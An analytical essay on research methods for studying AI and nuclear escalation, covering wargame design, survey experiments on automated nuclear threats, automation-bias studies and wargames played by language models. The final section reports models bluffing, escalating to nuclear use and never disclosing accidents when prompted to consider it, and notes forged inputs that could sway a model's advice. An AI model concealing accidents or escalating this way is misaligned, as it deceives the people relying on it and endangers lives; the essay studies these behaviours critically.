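A fictional setting only partly keeps players from acting out what they think Russia or China would do. During SIGNAL's development, the designers found that players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither was labelled. In Schneider and colleagues' game, 59 per cent of players had a real country in mind, but they named so many different ones that no single case is likely to have driven the results. Fictional states also let officials play without worrying that they are revealing secrets. Lamparth and colleagues instead chose the Taiwan Strait,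 which gives players details that real advisers would weigh. But in a game about AI, players would also bring beliefs about whose software works if the countries were real. The collision game, in which a deceived Blue vessel rams a Red ship, should therefore use invented states. The researchers could repeat some of the games with real states to see whether the results change.

Menus make decisions easy to count, but they also suggest actions to players. A cabinet that sees a nuclear strike on the same list as sanctions may come to regard it as an ordinary option. Letting players propose their own moves avoids this, but their answers fall into more categories, so researchers need more games. Schneider and colleagues used a menu and also asked for a written plan, which is probably the best compromise. One team's plan called for "dead hand" orders for its nuclear forces to retaliate automatically,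 a detail that a menu alone could easily have missed.

Someone must decide the outcome of each move. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes two options. A single facilitator can rule on simple games, while a separate panel, known as a white cell, helps when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. Umpires can handle moves that nobody foresaw, but an umpire who thinks AI is dangerous may unintentionally make the AI crises turn out worse. Ideally, the umpire would not know which condition a team is in. This is hard to arrange because players may reveal their condition, for example by mentioning a robot ship, so each umpire should at least handle the same number of games from each condition.

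SIGNAL has fixed rules and no umpire, so every game is judged the same way, but the designers' assumptions affect every result. A high-yield weapon permanently destroys six hexagons and a low-yield weapon destroys one. If the rules had also taken income from the attacker, players would presumably have used both weapons less often.

Opponents can be live or scripted. SIGNAL's players bluffed one another, and made and broke alliances. Schneider and colleagues' teams had no live opponent, and their response to the milder scenario did not affect the more intense one. Every team therefore faced the same situation and counted as a separate observation, whereas a three-player SIGNAL game yields only one. The lack of a live opponent is a serious limitation for testing claims about misreading, because a spiral of mutual fear requires two sides. Schneider and colleagues reply that their players thought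 ahead anyway. Many wrote plans of the form "if Other State does this, we will do that", and some saved their cyber weapon for later.

CSIS used what wargamers call a 1.5-sided design. The rival seemed to react, but it followed a script that escalated whatever the players did. Such a game can't show AI helping to end a crisis, because nothing the players do can end it. An AI-run adversary might eventually solve this problem, since it could respond to each team while working from the same instructions every time. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic crisis game in which NATO defence attachés faced such an adversary. In a study of AI, though, players might behave differently just because they knew their opponent was an AI.

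Researchers can describe the AI under test on paper or let players use it. CSIS described an AI in an intelligence estimate, and Lamparth and colleagues gave figures for the accuracy of an AI weapon. A description is easy to prepare and identical for everyone. It is enough for testing how people react to a rival's AI, but not for testing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, because players never see any output. The CIA's *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) reports on a game that used a live system, pairing six human players with AI agents, each with its own temperament. A live system is realistic, but it may give each team different advice, and researchers then can't tell whether a team reacted to the AI or to the particular advice.

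A scripted tool seems best for testing a decision aid. All teams would receive the same assessment at the same moment, for example that Red is preparing to launch. It would be labeled as coming from software in the treatment condition and from human analysts in the control condition. In some games the assessment should be wrong, and the briefing should contain enough evidence for an attentive team to notice the error. Researchers could then measure how often teams act on a wrong assessment from each source.

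Mentioning a technology can change how people play. Schneider and colleagues gave every team both cyber handouts, even when there was no vulnerability to describe, so all teams were thinking about cyberattacks. They also advertised most of the games simply as an international crisis. It also helps to vary something that should affect how people play. Lamparth and colleagues' teams responded to whether China sought to escalate or to keep the status quo. The players were clearly reading their briefings, which makes the null result for the AI weapon's accuracy somewhat more believable.

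### What SIGNAL's numbers mean

Reddie and Goldblum analysed their games with logistic regression, which works in log odds. A log odds of x corresponds to a probability of:

p = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games, with or without the tailored weapons. The constant for control games is 0.981, which gives a probability of 0.727. The treatment adds 0.021 to the constant, which raises the probability to 0.731.

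The standard error of the treatment coefficient is 0.218, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is:

0.021 ± 1.96 × 0.218, or −0.406 to 0.448

With the control rate held at 73 per cent, that range corresponds to nuclear use in 64 to 81 per cent of treatment games. The tailored weapons might have lowered nuclear use by as much as 9 percentage points or raised it by as much as 8.

This null result is much more informative than CSIS's. The 90 per cent interval, which an equivalence test uses, runs from about −7 to +7 points, so a reader whose smallest effect of interest is 10 points can conclude that the effect in this game was smaller, but a reader concerned about 5 points cannot. With this many games, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 11 points or a fall of about 13, but only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 5. A reliable test for 5 points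 would need nearly 1,200 games per condition, and Reddie and Goldblum believe their 425 games were already the largest wargaming dataset ever collected.

They also report an analysis of nuclear use by player, with 850 observations, which probably adds no evidence, although they take its similar result as reassurance. The coefficient and the constant match those in the game-level analysis to three decimal places, the log likelihood (a measure of fit) is twice as large, and the standard error is smaller by a factor of √2. Entering every game twice, once for each nuclear-armed player, would produce the same figures. Their separate analysis of who used nuclear weapons first does distinguish between players, and it also shows almost no effect of the tailored weapons.

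The researchers kept only games that lasted at least three full rounds and in which all three players stayed to the end. If people tend to quit after a nuclear strike on their cities, this rule removes games with nuclear strikes from the data. That would bias the comparison if it happened more often in one condition than in the other, so readers need the number of excluded games in each condition.

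### When players know the last round

SIGNAL's players knew that the game would end after five rounds. In the last round, a player can use nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation, which no real leader can count on. Reddie and Goldblum therefore repeated the analysis without each game's final round. The share of games with nuclear use fell to about 61 per cent in the control group and 66 per cent in the treatment group. This means that in roughly one in six of the control games with nuclear use, players used nuclear weapons only in the final round.

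*Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) reports that the results hold without the last round. The effect remains statistically insignificant, but the estimate grows from less than half a point to 5 points. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −4 to +13, so it no longer excludes a rise of 10 points, as the full data do. A preregistration would have fixed the main analysis in advance. The analysis without the last round seems more relevant to the question, because leaders in a crisis have to expect a reply.

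Dropping the last round from the analysis doesn't fully solve the problem, because players who know when the game will end may start to change their behaviour a round earlier. Researchers could instead hide when the game will end, for instance by giving it a one in three chance of stopping after each round from the fourth onwards. Some games would then last longer and offer more opportunities for nuclear use, so the researchers should draw the lengths beforehand and use the same set in both conditions.

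### The same question in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people on the same question. Respondents advised a leader through three events modelled on the game: a rival's plan for a military base nearby, a cyberattack from an unknown source and a nuclear threat. About 33 per cent of those with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with 64 per cent of those who also had tailored weapons. The second group was therefore about twice as likely to recommend it. The article's figure of roughly three times as likely is a comparison of odds, not probabilities.

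A rise of 31 or 32 points is far outside the range the game allows, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The two methods seem to have measured different things.

Part of the survey's effect may come from the number of nuclear options it offered. Respondents with tailored weapons had three and the others had one, and all of them could recommend as many actions as they liked. Someone who selects many actions is more likely to include a nuclear one when there are more of them. The effect also shrank as the answers required more commitment. About 9 per cent of respondents without tailored weapons and 15 per cent of those with them made nuclear use their top recommendation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

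Some participants also appeared to substitute tailored weapons for high-yield ones. The share who recommended a high-yield weapon fell from about 33 to 20 per cent when tailored weapons were available. The shift among SIGNAL's players was in the same direction but much smaller, and it was not statistically significant.

In the survey, smaller nuclear weapons made people more willing to consider nuclear use. In the game, which added rivals who could retaliate and cards that used up resources, the difference nearly disappeared. However, players used nuclear weapons so often even without the smaller ones that there was less room for an increase. For research on AI, a survey is a cheap way to find out whether a machine's advice makes people more willing to consider an option, but it would be risky to infer from a survey alone that leaders would act on that advice. Researchers who want to compare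 the two methods should recruit survey respondents and players from the same pool, give them the same options and count the same decision.

### Stakes, the pull towards action and the high rate of nuclear use

Wargame players know that nobody will die, so they may take the outcome less seriously than they would in a real crisis. Reddie and colleagues answer that players come to care about the outcome in a way survey respondents don't, because they compete and have to live with the results of their earlier moves. Schneider and colleagues point to the hours of discussion within a team, and cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled participants starting to see a game as real, or as something that could become real.

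These replies make it plausible that players are paying attention, but not that they are afraid. When researchers compare two conditions, the lack of fear is a problem only if it changes the effect of AI, rather than making everyone a little more reckless. It could change that effect in either direction, because a frightened leader might rely more on the machine's advice or might refuse to trust a machine with so much at stake. Researchers could run a weak test of this by offering some players a cash bonus that they lose if a nuclear weapon hits their state.

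Critics also suspect that games push players towards action, because waiting is dull for people who have given up an afternoon to play. Reddie and Goldblum say they designed SIGNAL to be competitive without forcing a war. Two of its three goals are economic, and the third rewards keeping territory rather than conquering it. But players compete for the highest relative score, so destroying a rival's cities can help a player as much as building their own. Schneider and colleagues have better evidence that players can show restraint. In their milder scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and even in the more intense one, only 37 per cent invaded Other State.

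Designers can also tilt a game towards action by adjusting the scenario until something happens. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) say they were surprised when their AI players avoided war. They then raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. That is a sensible way to explore, and they are open about it. In an experiment, however, researchers should finish all such adjustments in pilot games and then preregister the final scenario.

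SIGNAL's rate of nuclear use is the hardest number to defend. Players used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of its control games, about eight times the rate in Schneider and colleagues' more intense scenario. Removing the last round explains only a small part of the gap, but the games differ in many other ways. SIGNAL's players were strangers who played online as individuals and competed for a score, while Schneider and colleagues' were mostly professionals who played in person, in teams and without a score. Reddie and Goldblum themselves list team decisions, the number of players and the winning conditions as questions for further study.

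Reinhardt and colleagues reply that the project does not assess any real policy or conflict. They say it tests how the distribution of behaviour changes under controlled conditions, so only the difference between conditions matters. This is partly right, but the level of the behaviour affects how to interpret the difference. The upper end of SIGNAL's interval is an increase of about 57 per cent in the odds. If the same ratio applied to a crisis with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, the risk would rise to about 1.6 per cent, which most people would consider a large increase. No one knows whether ratios from an online game carry over to a real crisis.

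A high baseline also makes it less useful to measure only whether a game goes nuclear, and the speed of escalation may be more informative. In preliminary data that Reinhardt and colleagues present only as an illustration, games with tailored weapons generally escalated faster once conflict had begun, although about the same share eventually went nuclear. Speed would be a natural main outcome for testing claims about AI, since many of them concern lost decision time.

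### A checklist for judging a published game

- Did the researchers file their hypothesis, main outcome and number of games before the first game, and does the publication match that record?
- Did they assign the AI condition at random? If they assigned individuals who then talked to one another, how many separate conversations were there?
- How large an effect does the confidence interval still allow, in percentage points and as a ratio?
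- How many games did the researchers exclude after assigning the conditions, and was the number similar in each?
- Apart from the AI, did both conditions have the same menu, the same military strength and the same amount of briefing material?
- Did players understand what the AI did? If the claim is about trusting its advice, did they receive any?
- Could players wait, back down or end the crisis, and did the game ever reward them for it?
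- Who decided the consequences of a move, and did that person know which condition the players were in?
- Did players know when the game would end, and does the result survive without the last round?
- How often did the control group use nuclear weapons, and do the researchers explain why?
- Are the rules, briefings and data public, so that a sceptic can run the game again?

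## Repeating experiments in other countries and with decision-makers

A well-run experiment measures an effect among its participants, but the same effect may not appear in a Russian general staff or an Indian cabinet. How far a result holds for people and situations outside the study is called external validity. Leaders may respond differently from the public because they have advisers, secret intelligence and careers to lose, while most members of the public rarely think about nuclear weapons. The same text can also put readers from different countries in different positions. If a story describes a Russian nuclear threat against Britain, a British reader's country is the target, while a Russian reader's own government is making the threat.

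Researchers can only find out whether a result holds for other people by repeating the experiment with them. Survey experiments are the easiest to repeat, because each respondent reads one randomly chosen version of a scenario and answers questions about it. Their drawback is that they can give different results from a game, as when SIGNAL's companion survey found a large effect where the game found almost none.

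### One threat, three samples

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether a nuclear threat works better when a machine would carry it out. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe because carrying them out risks destruction in return. In theory, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer makes the threat more believable by giving up the chance to back out. If that is right, automation could tempt aggressive states by making nuclear blackmail more effective.

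In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The control condition includes only this threat. In the treatment condition, Putin adds that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both conditions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

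In September 2023 the researchers tested this with 800 UK adults on the survey platform Prolific, some of whom read a third, vaguer threat. Automation raised the perceived likelihood of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and of an accidental launch by over 13 points. It also made people more willing to back down. Among those who read about the automated system, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 per cent in the control group.

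Three other preregistered predictions failed. Automation did not make respondents feel significantly more threatened by Russia, more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any nuclear threat left people so alarmed and hostile to disarmament that automation could add little. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. A future study could test it with a milder crisis.

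The second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 UK adults and slightly different wording. In the first study, the treatment group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, and the control group read that Putin would. The researchers removed both sentences because a real system might include an override and the stark contrast could have inflated the effect. Automation still made the threat more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later essay on the website War on the Rocks, reports a rise of over 13 points, which appears to come from this study. If so, the effect did not depend on the removed sentences. Willingness to back down moved in the predicted direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

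The third study, in October 2024, used the second study's wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Their results were almost the reverse of the public's. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, and did not think automation made accidents significantly more likely. But they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated.

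The MPs saw both versions, in random order, because there were so few of them. When each person reads only one version, differences between people add noise to the comparison, since some are simply gloomier about Russia than others. Much of that noise cancels out when each person answers both. With N people and a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the estimated effect is:

- one version each: 4σ² / N
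- both versions each: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / N

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. If it is 0.5, then 117 MPs who read both versions provide as much information as 468 who read one each, and the House of Commons has only 650 members. People who see both versions may guess the purpose of the study, or repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological research to defend the design. Readers could also compare answers to only the first version each MP saw, but with fewer than 60 MPs per version, the estimate would be very rough.

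The MPs' result for credibility probably isn't just due to a lack of data. If their estimates had a standard deviation of 30 points and ρ was 0.5, the 95 per cent interval would extend only about 5 points either side of zero, which excludes an effect as large as the public's. But both the sample and the design changed, so it's unclear whether MPs really think differently from the public or just repeated their earlier answers.

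The result also fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they find the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for retreating. The experiment tested neither explanation. The p-value for backing down was about 0.02, and a simple correction for the three outcomes MPs were asked about would raise it to about 0.06. The researchers call the evidence from the three studies "somewhat inconsistent", and their later essay describes the changes in attitudes as "meaningful but modest".

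### Whether the public can stand in for leaders

Researchers can learn about leaders from surveys of the public if the two groups react alike, or if leaders follow public opinion. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined the first possibility by collecting 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both ordinary citizens and elites, such as politicians, officials and military officers. For 88 per cent of these treatments, the effects on the two groups did not differ significantly.

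Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed Kertzer's broad finding but identified a weakness in it. After they excluded unsuitable cases and pooled similar ones, only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites. This matters because the two groups will appear to react alike if a treatment affects neither. Among the treatments that did move the public, the effects on the two groups differed 43 per cent of the time, and among those that moved elites, 63 per cent. These figures may exaggerate the gap, because an effect in a small elite sample has to be large to reach significance. Kertzer's finding supports testing a scenario on the public first, but it is weak grounds for not testing it on politicians as well.

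Even if two groups react alike to new information, they can start from very different positions. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports substantial differences between elites and the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, describes public support for nuclear use as alarmingly high and easy to change. He attributes the gap partly to how little the public knows, and how rarely it thinks, about nuclear weapons. A survey of the public may therefore estimate the *effect* of AI on leaders reasonably well but greatly overstate how many of them would use a nuclear weapon.

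Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, studied the other possibility, that leaders follow the public. They surveyed 103 British parliamentarians and, in policy roles, 420 US and 406 UK government employees. The scenarios did not involve AI. Respondents imagined advising their president or prime minister after an Iranian chemical attack had killed thousands of their country's troops. In one version, 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response; in another, 81 per cent opposed it. In a separate scenario, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons against Indian forces, and respondents judged whether India's prime minister would want to respond with nuclear weapons. The researchers varied Indian public opinion in the same way.

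| Answered "likely", with the public opposed → in favour | US government employees | UK government employees | UK parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | 34% → 57% | 26% → 42% | 19% → 35% |
| Expect India's leader to prefer a nuclear strike | 61% → 82% | 58% → 83% | 64% → 77% |

Public opinion moved all three groups in the same direction, although the parliamentarians' result for Iran fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). This supports surveying the public, since public attitudes could matter even if leaders don't share them. The results are less useful for ranking countries, because the order depends on the scale. Public opinion on Iran had the largest effect on the Americans in percentage points, but the largest effect on the parliamentarians as a ratio, because their support almost doubled from a low base. Researchers therefore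 need to choose the scale before they see the data.

In a third scenario, a North Korean nuclear attack, public support raised the share who would advise nuclear retaliation by 9 to 11 points in all three samples, but the effect was statistically significant only among the UK government employees. Treating a difference in significance as a difference between groups is a common mistake. The estimates here were nearly the same, so they don't show that British officials listen to the public on retaliation and American officials don't.

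### The same task in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest cross-national study of military AI and human judgement. It examined automation bias in 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

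Respondents had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

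People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. Their predicted rate peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

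The study provides less evidence about differences between countries than its size suggests. Its main statistical models allow the average rate of switching to vary by country but assume that AI advice has the same effect in all of them, so they can't show whether Chinese respondents trust an algorithm more than Swedish respondents do. Testing that would require estimating the effect separately for each country.

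Respondents also struggled to tell the aircraft apart in practice, getting an average of 2.65 of the five rounds right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to reject advice, so switching answers may reflect sensible humility as well as automation bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials.

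The cadets also scored 77 per cent in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but it is still hard to attribute to military training because the public survey dates from 2022, before ChatGPT had become familiar, and mostly covered countries other than the cadets' own. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task has not changed and that ordinary people's knowledge of AI has not changed much. Surveying American students in the same month as the cadets would have made that argument unnecessary.

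### What a comparison between countries costs

Measuring a difference between two countries' effects takes far more people than measuring one effect, because both estimates are uncertain and the uncertainties add up. If N people in one country are split evenly between two versions, the variance of the estimated effect is 4σ²/N. With N people in each of two countries, the variance of the difference between their effects is:

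4σ²/N + 4σ²/N = 8σ²/N

Bringing this back down to 4σ²/N requires 2N people in each country, or 4N in total. That is four times the sample of a single-country study, and it is enough only to detect a difference as large as the original effect.

In the automated-threat study, that would mean a rise of 12 points in one country and none in the other. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a single-country study needs about 196 people to detect a 12-point effect with the usual 80 per cent power. Detecting a 12-point difference in effect between two countries takes about 785 people. If the effects are 12 points in one country and 6 in the other, which is more believable, the study needs about 3,140 people, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample.

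Smetana and colleagues did not mainly aim to make this kind of comparison, and their samples were too small for it. On Iran, public opinion moved American officials by 23 points and British officials by 16. With roughly 140 people per version, the 95 per cent interval for that 7-point difference runs from about −9 to +23, so the Americans may have been much more responsive than the British, or somewhat less.

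### A replication in Britain, France and Germany

The United Kingdom, France and Germany would suit a first replication of the automated-threat study. As NATO members, all three have the same treaty commitment to Estonia, so the scenario needs few changes. Germany is the only one of the three without nuclear weapons. Repeating the British survey at the same time as the others would separate differences between countries from changes since 2024.

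The core text would be the 2024 version, with the same invasion, threat, intelligence confirmation and description of the automated system in every country. Only the names of the respondent's country and its intelligence agencies would vary. In the original scenario, the war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, which respondents now know to be false, so that detail has to change in every version.

Two translators would each produce a French or German version and agree on a joint text. Someone who had not seen the English would then translate it back so the researchers could check for changes in meaning. Back-translation would miss some errors, such as a German translator confusing *Drohung* (a threat somebody makes) with *Bedrohung* (a danger somebody poses), because both come back into English as "threat". It is therefore worth asking a dozen or so people in each country to retell the scenario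 in their own words before the survey begins.

After the main questions, respondents would answer a few comprehension questions about what would trigger a launch, whether a person had to approve it, and whether intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. Suppose automation raises perceived risk by 14 points among people who understand the text and has no effect on the rest. If 90 per cent of Britons and 70 per cent of Germans understand it, the measured effects will be 12.6 and 9.8 points, even though those who understand it react identically in both countries. The researchers should report these shares but keep everyone in the main analysis. The automated version may be harder to follow, so dropping people who fail the comprehension questions would leave different kinds of people in the two conditions.

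The plan for a joint analysis belongs in the preregistration. A simple model is:

y = a(country) + b(country) × automated + error

Here *y* is the perceived chance of nuclear use, and *automated* is 1 for the automated threat and 0 for the ordinary one. Each country has its own baseline, *a*, and its own effect, *b*. The baseline accounts for national habits, such as a tendency to give high percentages. The main test would check whether the average of the three effects is above zero, and a second would compare the effects with one another. If the smallest difference the researchers want to detect between two countries' effects is 6 points, and they correct for three comparisons, they need about 2,100 people per country, or 6,300 in all. With fewer people, they should still estimate the average effect but avoid ranking the countries.

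Members of the three parliaments would read both versions, as the British MPs did. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons* describes a survey of German citizens and parliamentarians, so it is possible to survey members of parliament in Germany. An additional group from each public, chosen at random, should read both versions. Comparing the politicians with that group would show whether the British MPs' unusual results came from their being politicians or from their seeing both threats.

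If the average effect on the public were close to zero, the claim that automation makes nuclear threats more credible would be seriously weakened. If it were about 12 points in all three countries, the claim would be much stronger for western European publics. A smaller effect in Germany would be harder to interpret. It might be because Germany has no nuclear arsenal of its own, but Germany also differs from Britain and France in many other ways, and three countries are too few to show which difference is responsible.

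### China, Russia, India and Pakistan

The evidence is thinnest for the countries that matter most to many of the claims about AI and escalation. Horowitz and Kahn asked urban respondents in China and Russia about identifying aircraft, not about nuclear weapons. Smetana and colleagues asked Americans and Britons to guess what an Indian leader would do in an India–Pakistan scenario. The surveys they review on public support for nuclear strikes come from the United States and friendly countries (Britain, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea). None of this work measures how Indians or Pakistanis respond to military AI, or how people in China, Russia, India or Pakistan respond to an automated nuclear threat.

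If Russians read a translated copy of the Estonia scenario, they would be judging their own president's threat. Their answers would measure approval of the threat rather than willingness to back down, and some might not answer honestly. A scenario with an invented aggressor would largely avoid these problems. Chinese respondents could read the same scenario, if the authorities allowed the survey.

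In India and Pakistan, researchers could mirror the scenario, so that each public reads about an automated threat from the other country. Even with identical wording, the two threats would not be equally believable, because India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and Pakistan has not. A pilot survey should therefore measure how plausible each threat seems before researchers compare the effects. Online panels in both countries would also tend to miss poorer and rural people. That matters for estimating public opinion, but less for a study of retired officers and diplomats, who are much closer to the people who would advise on a launch. A study of a few dozen of them, each reading both versions, could detect only a large effect, but even that would be new evidence about people with experience of these decisions.

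## Using language models as players

Testing the collision game with people would take about 2,900 players. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could probably play all the games in a day or two. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, expect AI players to finish hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to finish dozens. Researchers can also record the explanation a model generates at every turn. The conclusions they can draw from such games depend on whether the model is standing in for a leader or is itself being tested.

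### Stand-in or adviser

Researchers who use a language model in place of a human leader hope it will choose roughly as a leader would. If it did, they could use it to test most of the claims about AI and escalation, including whether leaders overreact when time is short or strike early when their arsenal looks vulnerable. They need evidence from outside the model to show that its choices resemble a leader's. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models yield data about language models, not about the people who decide on war.

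The other use is to test the model's own advice, which matters even if no leader lets a machine decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states won't hand launch decisions to language models, partly because an adversary could manipulate the input data, but that AI may already be making people more likely to go to war. To test claims about decision aids, researchers can check whether a model recommends escalation, whether it mistakes a false alarm for an attack, and whether forged satellite images change its recommendation. To measure automation bias, they also need a person who accepts or rejects the advice.

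Suppose a leader follows the model's advice with probability *u* and otherwise decides as he or she would have done alone. The model then changes the chance of, say, a nuclear threat by:

change = u × (a − h)

Suppose a model recommends a threat in 20 per cent of cases and a leader follows its advice half the time. If the leader would have made a threat unaided in 5 per cent of cases, the advice makes threats 7.5 percentage points more likely. If the leader would have made one in 30 per cent of cases, it makes threats 5 points less likely. Testing the model alone shows only how often it recommends a threat.

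### Twenty-one games between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

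In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action. The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a menu of 30 options:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
- a return to pre-crisis positions
- eleven steps without nuclear weapons, from a formal protest to all-out conventional war
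- ten nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities

No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but his scoring rules partly explain it. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A threat to destroy cities also earned much less territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count in the scoring. The models couldn't see the numerical value of each option, but they saw the results of earlier turns, so a player that wanted to win had good reason to escalate.

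The simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally raised a nuclear-level action by one to three rungs and told only the side responsible. That side's prompt (the instructions and information a model receives) included a suggestion to consider disclosing the accident, but no model did. Models also tended to treat their opponent's accidents as deliberate. This matters for the fear that states will misread autonomous systems, because a decision aid with the same habits might not suggest a reassuring call after a collision. Nobody has tested people with the same accidents, so it is unclear whether they would do better.

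Payne's most striking result is that GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. In the open-ended games, it lost all four games against the other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of six appearances (its game against itself counts as two). In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six out of eight and reached that level every time. Even with so few games, chance is unlikely to explain the difference in nuclear use.

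However, the games with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included one in which the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and, according to the briefing, survival required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 held back when there was no enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

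### Three meanings of 95 per cent

Payne's results spread through the press as a single figure, 95 per cent, attached to different events. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. According to HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study*, at least one nuclear weapon was fired in 20 of the 21 games. The news site Common Dreams wrote that the models decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of scenarios. Payne's own figures are:

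| Outcome | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling by at least one side | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Nuclear signalling by both sides | 20 of 21 | 95% |
| "Tactical use" by at least one side | 20 of 21 | 95% |
| "Strategic threat" by at least one side | 16 of 21 | 76% |

Even these categories may not show whether a nuclear weapon was used. Payne appears to count every action at or above a given rung, and his ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike. A game with such a threat but no explosion would then count as tactical use. He notes that three strategic threats came before anybody had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games in which nobody later used one, the share of games with nuclear use would be 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent. A test explosion meant as a warning counts only as signalling, although a weapon does go off.

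The share also depends on whether it counts games or players. Claude reached the level of tactical use in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The figure for games is higher than all three because a game counts if either side reaches that level. Accidents also complicate the count. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because the simulation had escalated a lesser action it had chosen. Payne gives two figures, 18 and 14 per cent, for how often opponents de-escalated after an action at or above the tactical level.

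Defining the outcome in advance would prevent most of this confusion. For claims about the nuclear threshold, the main outcome could be "either side chooses to detonate a nuclear weapon against a target". Researchers would count threats, test explosions and accidents separately.

### Why the models escalate

In League and Dawson's games, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war at first, even after Red received tactical nuclear weapons. They carried out nuclear demonstrations only in the first set-up. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

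They suspect that the goals a game sets, rather than anything in the models, cause the escalation. But they ran each set-up only a few times. If they had run three games with the goal and three without, and nuclear weapons had appeared in all of the first three and none of the others, a two-sided Fisher's exact test would still give a p-value of 0.10. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in both the goal and the moves allowed, since their models could make any move instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which change mattered.

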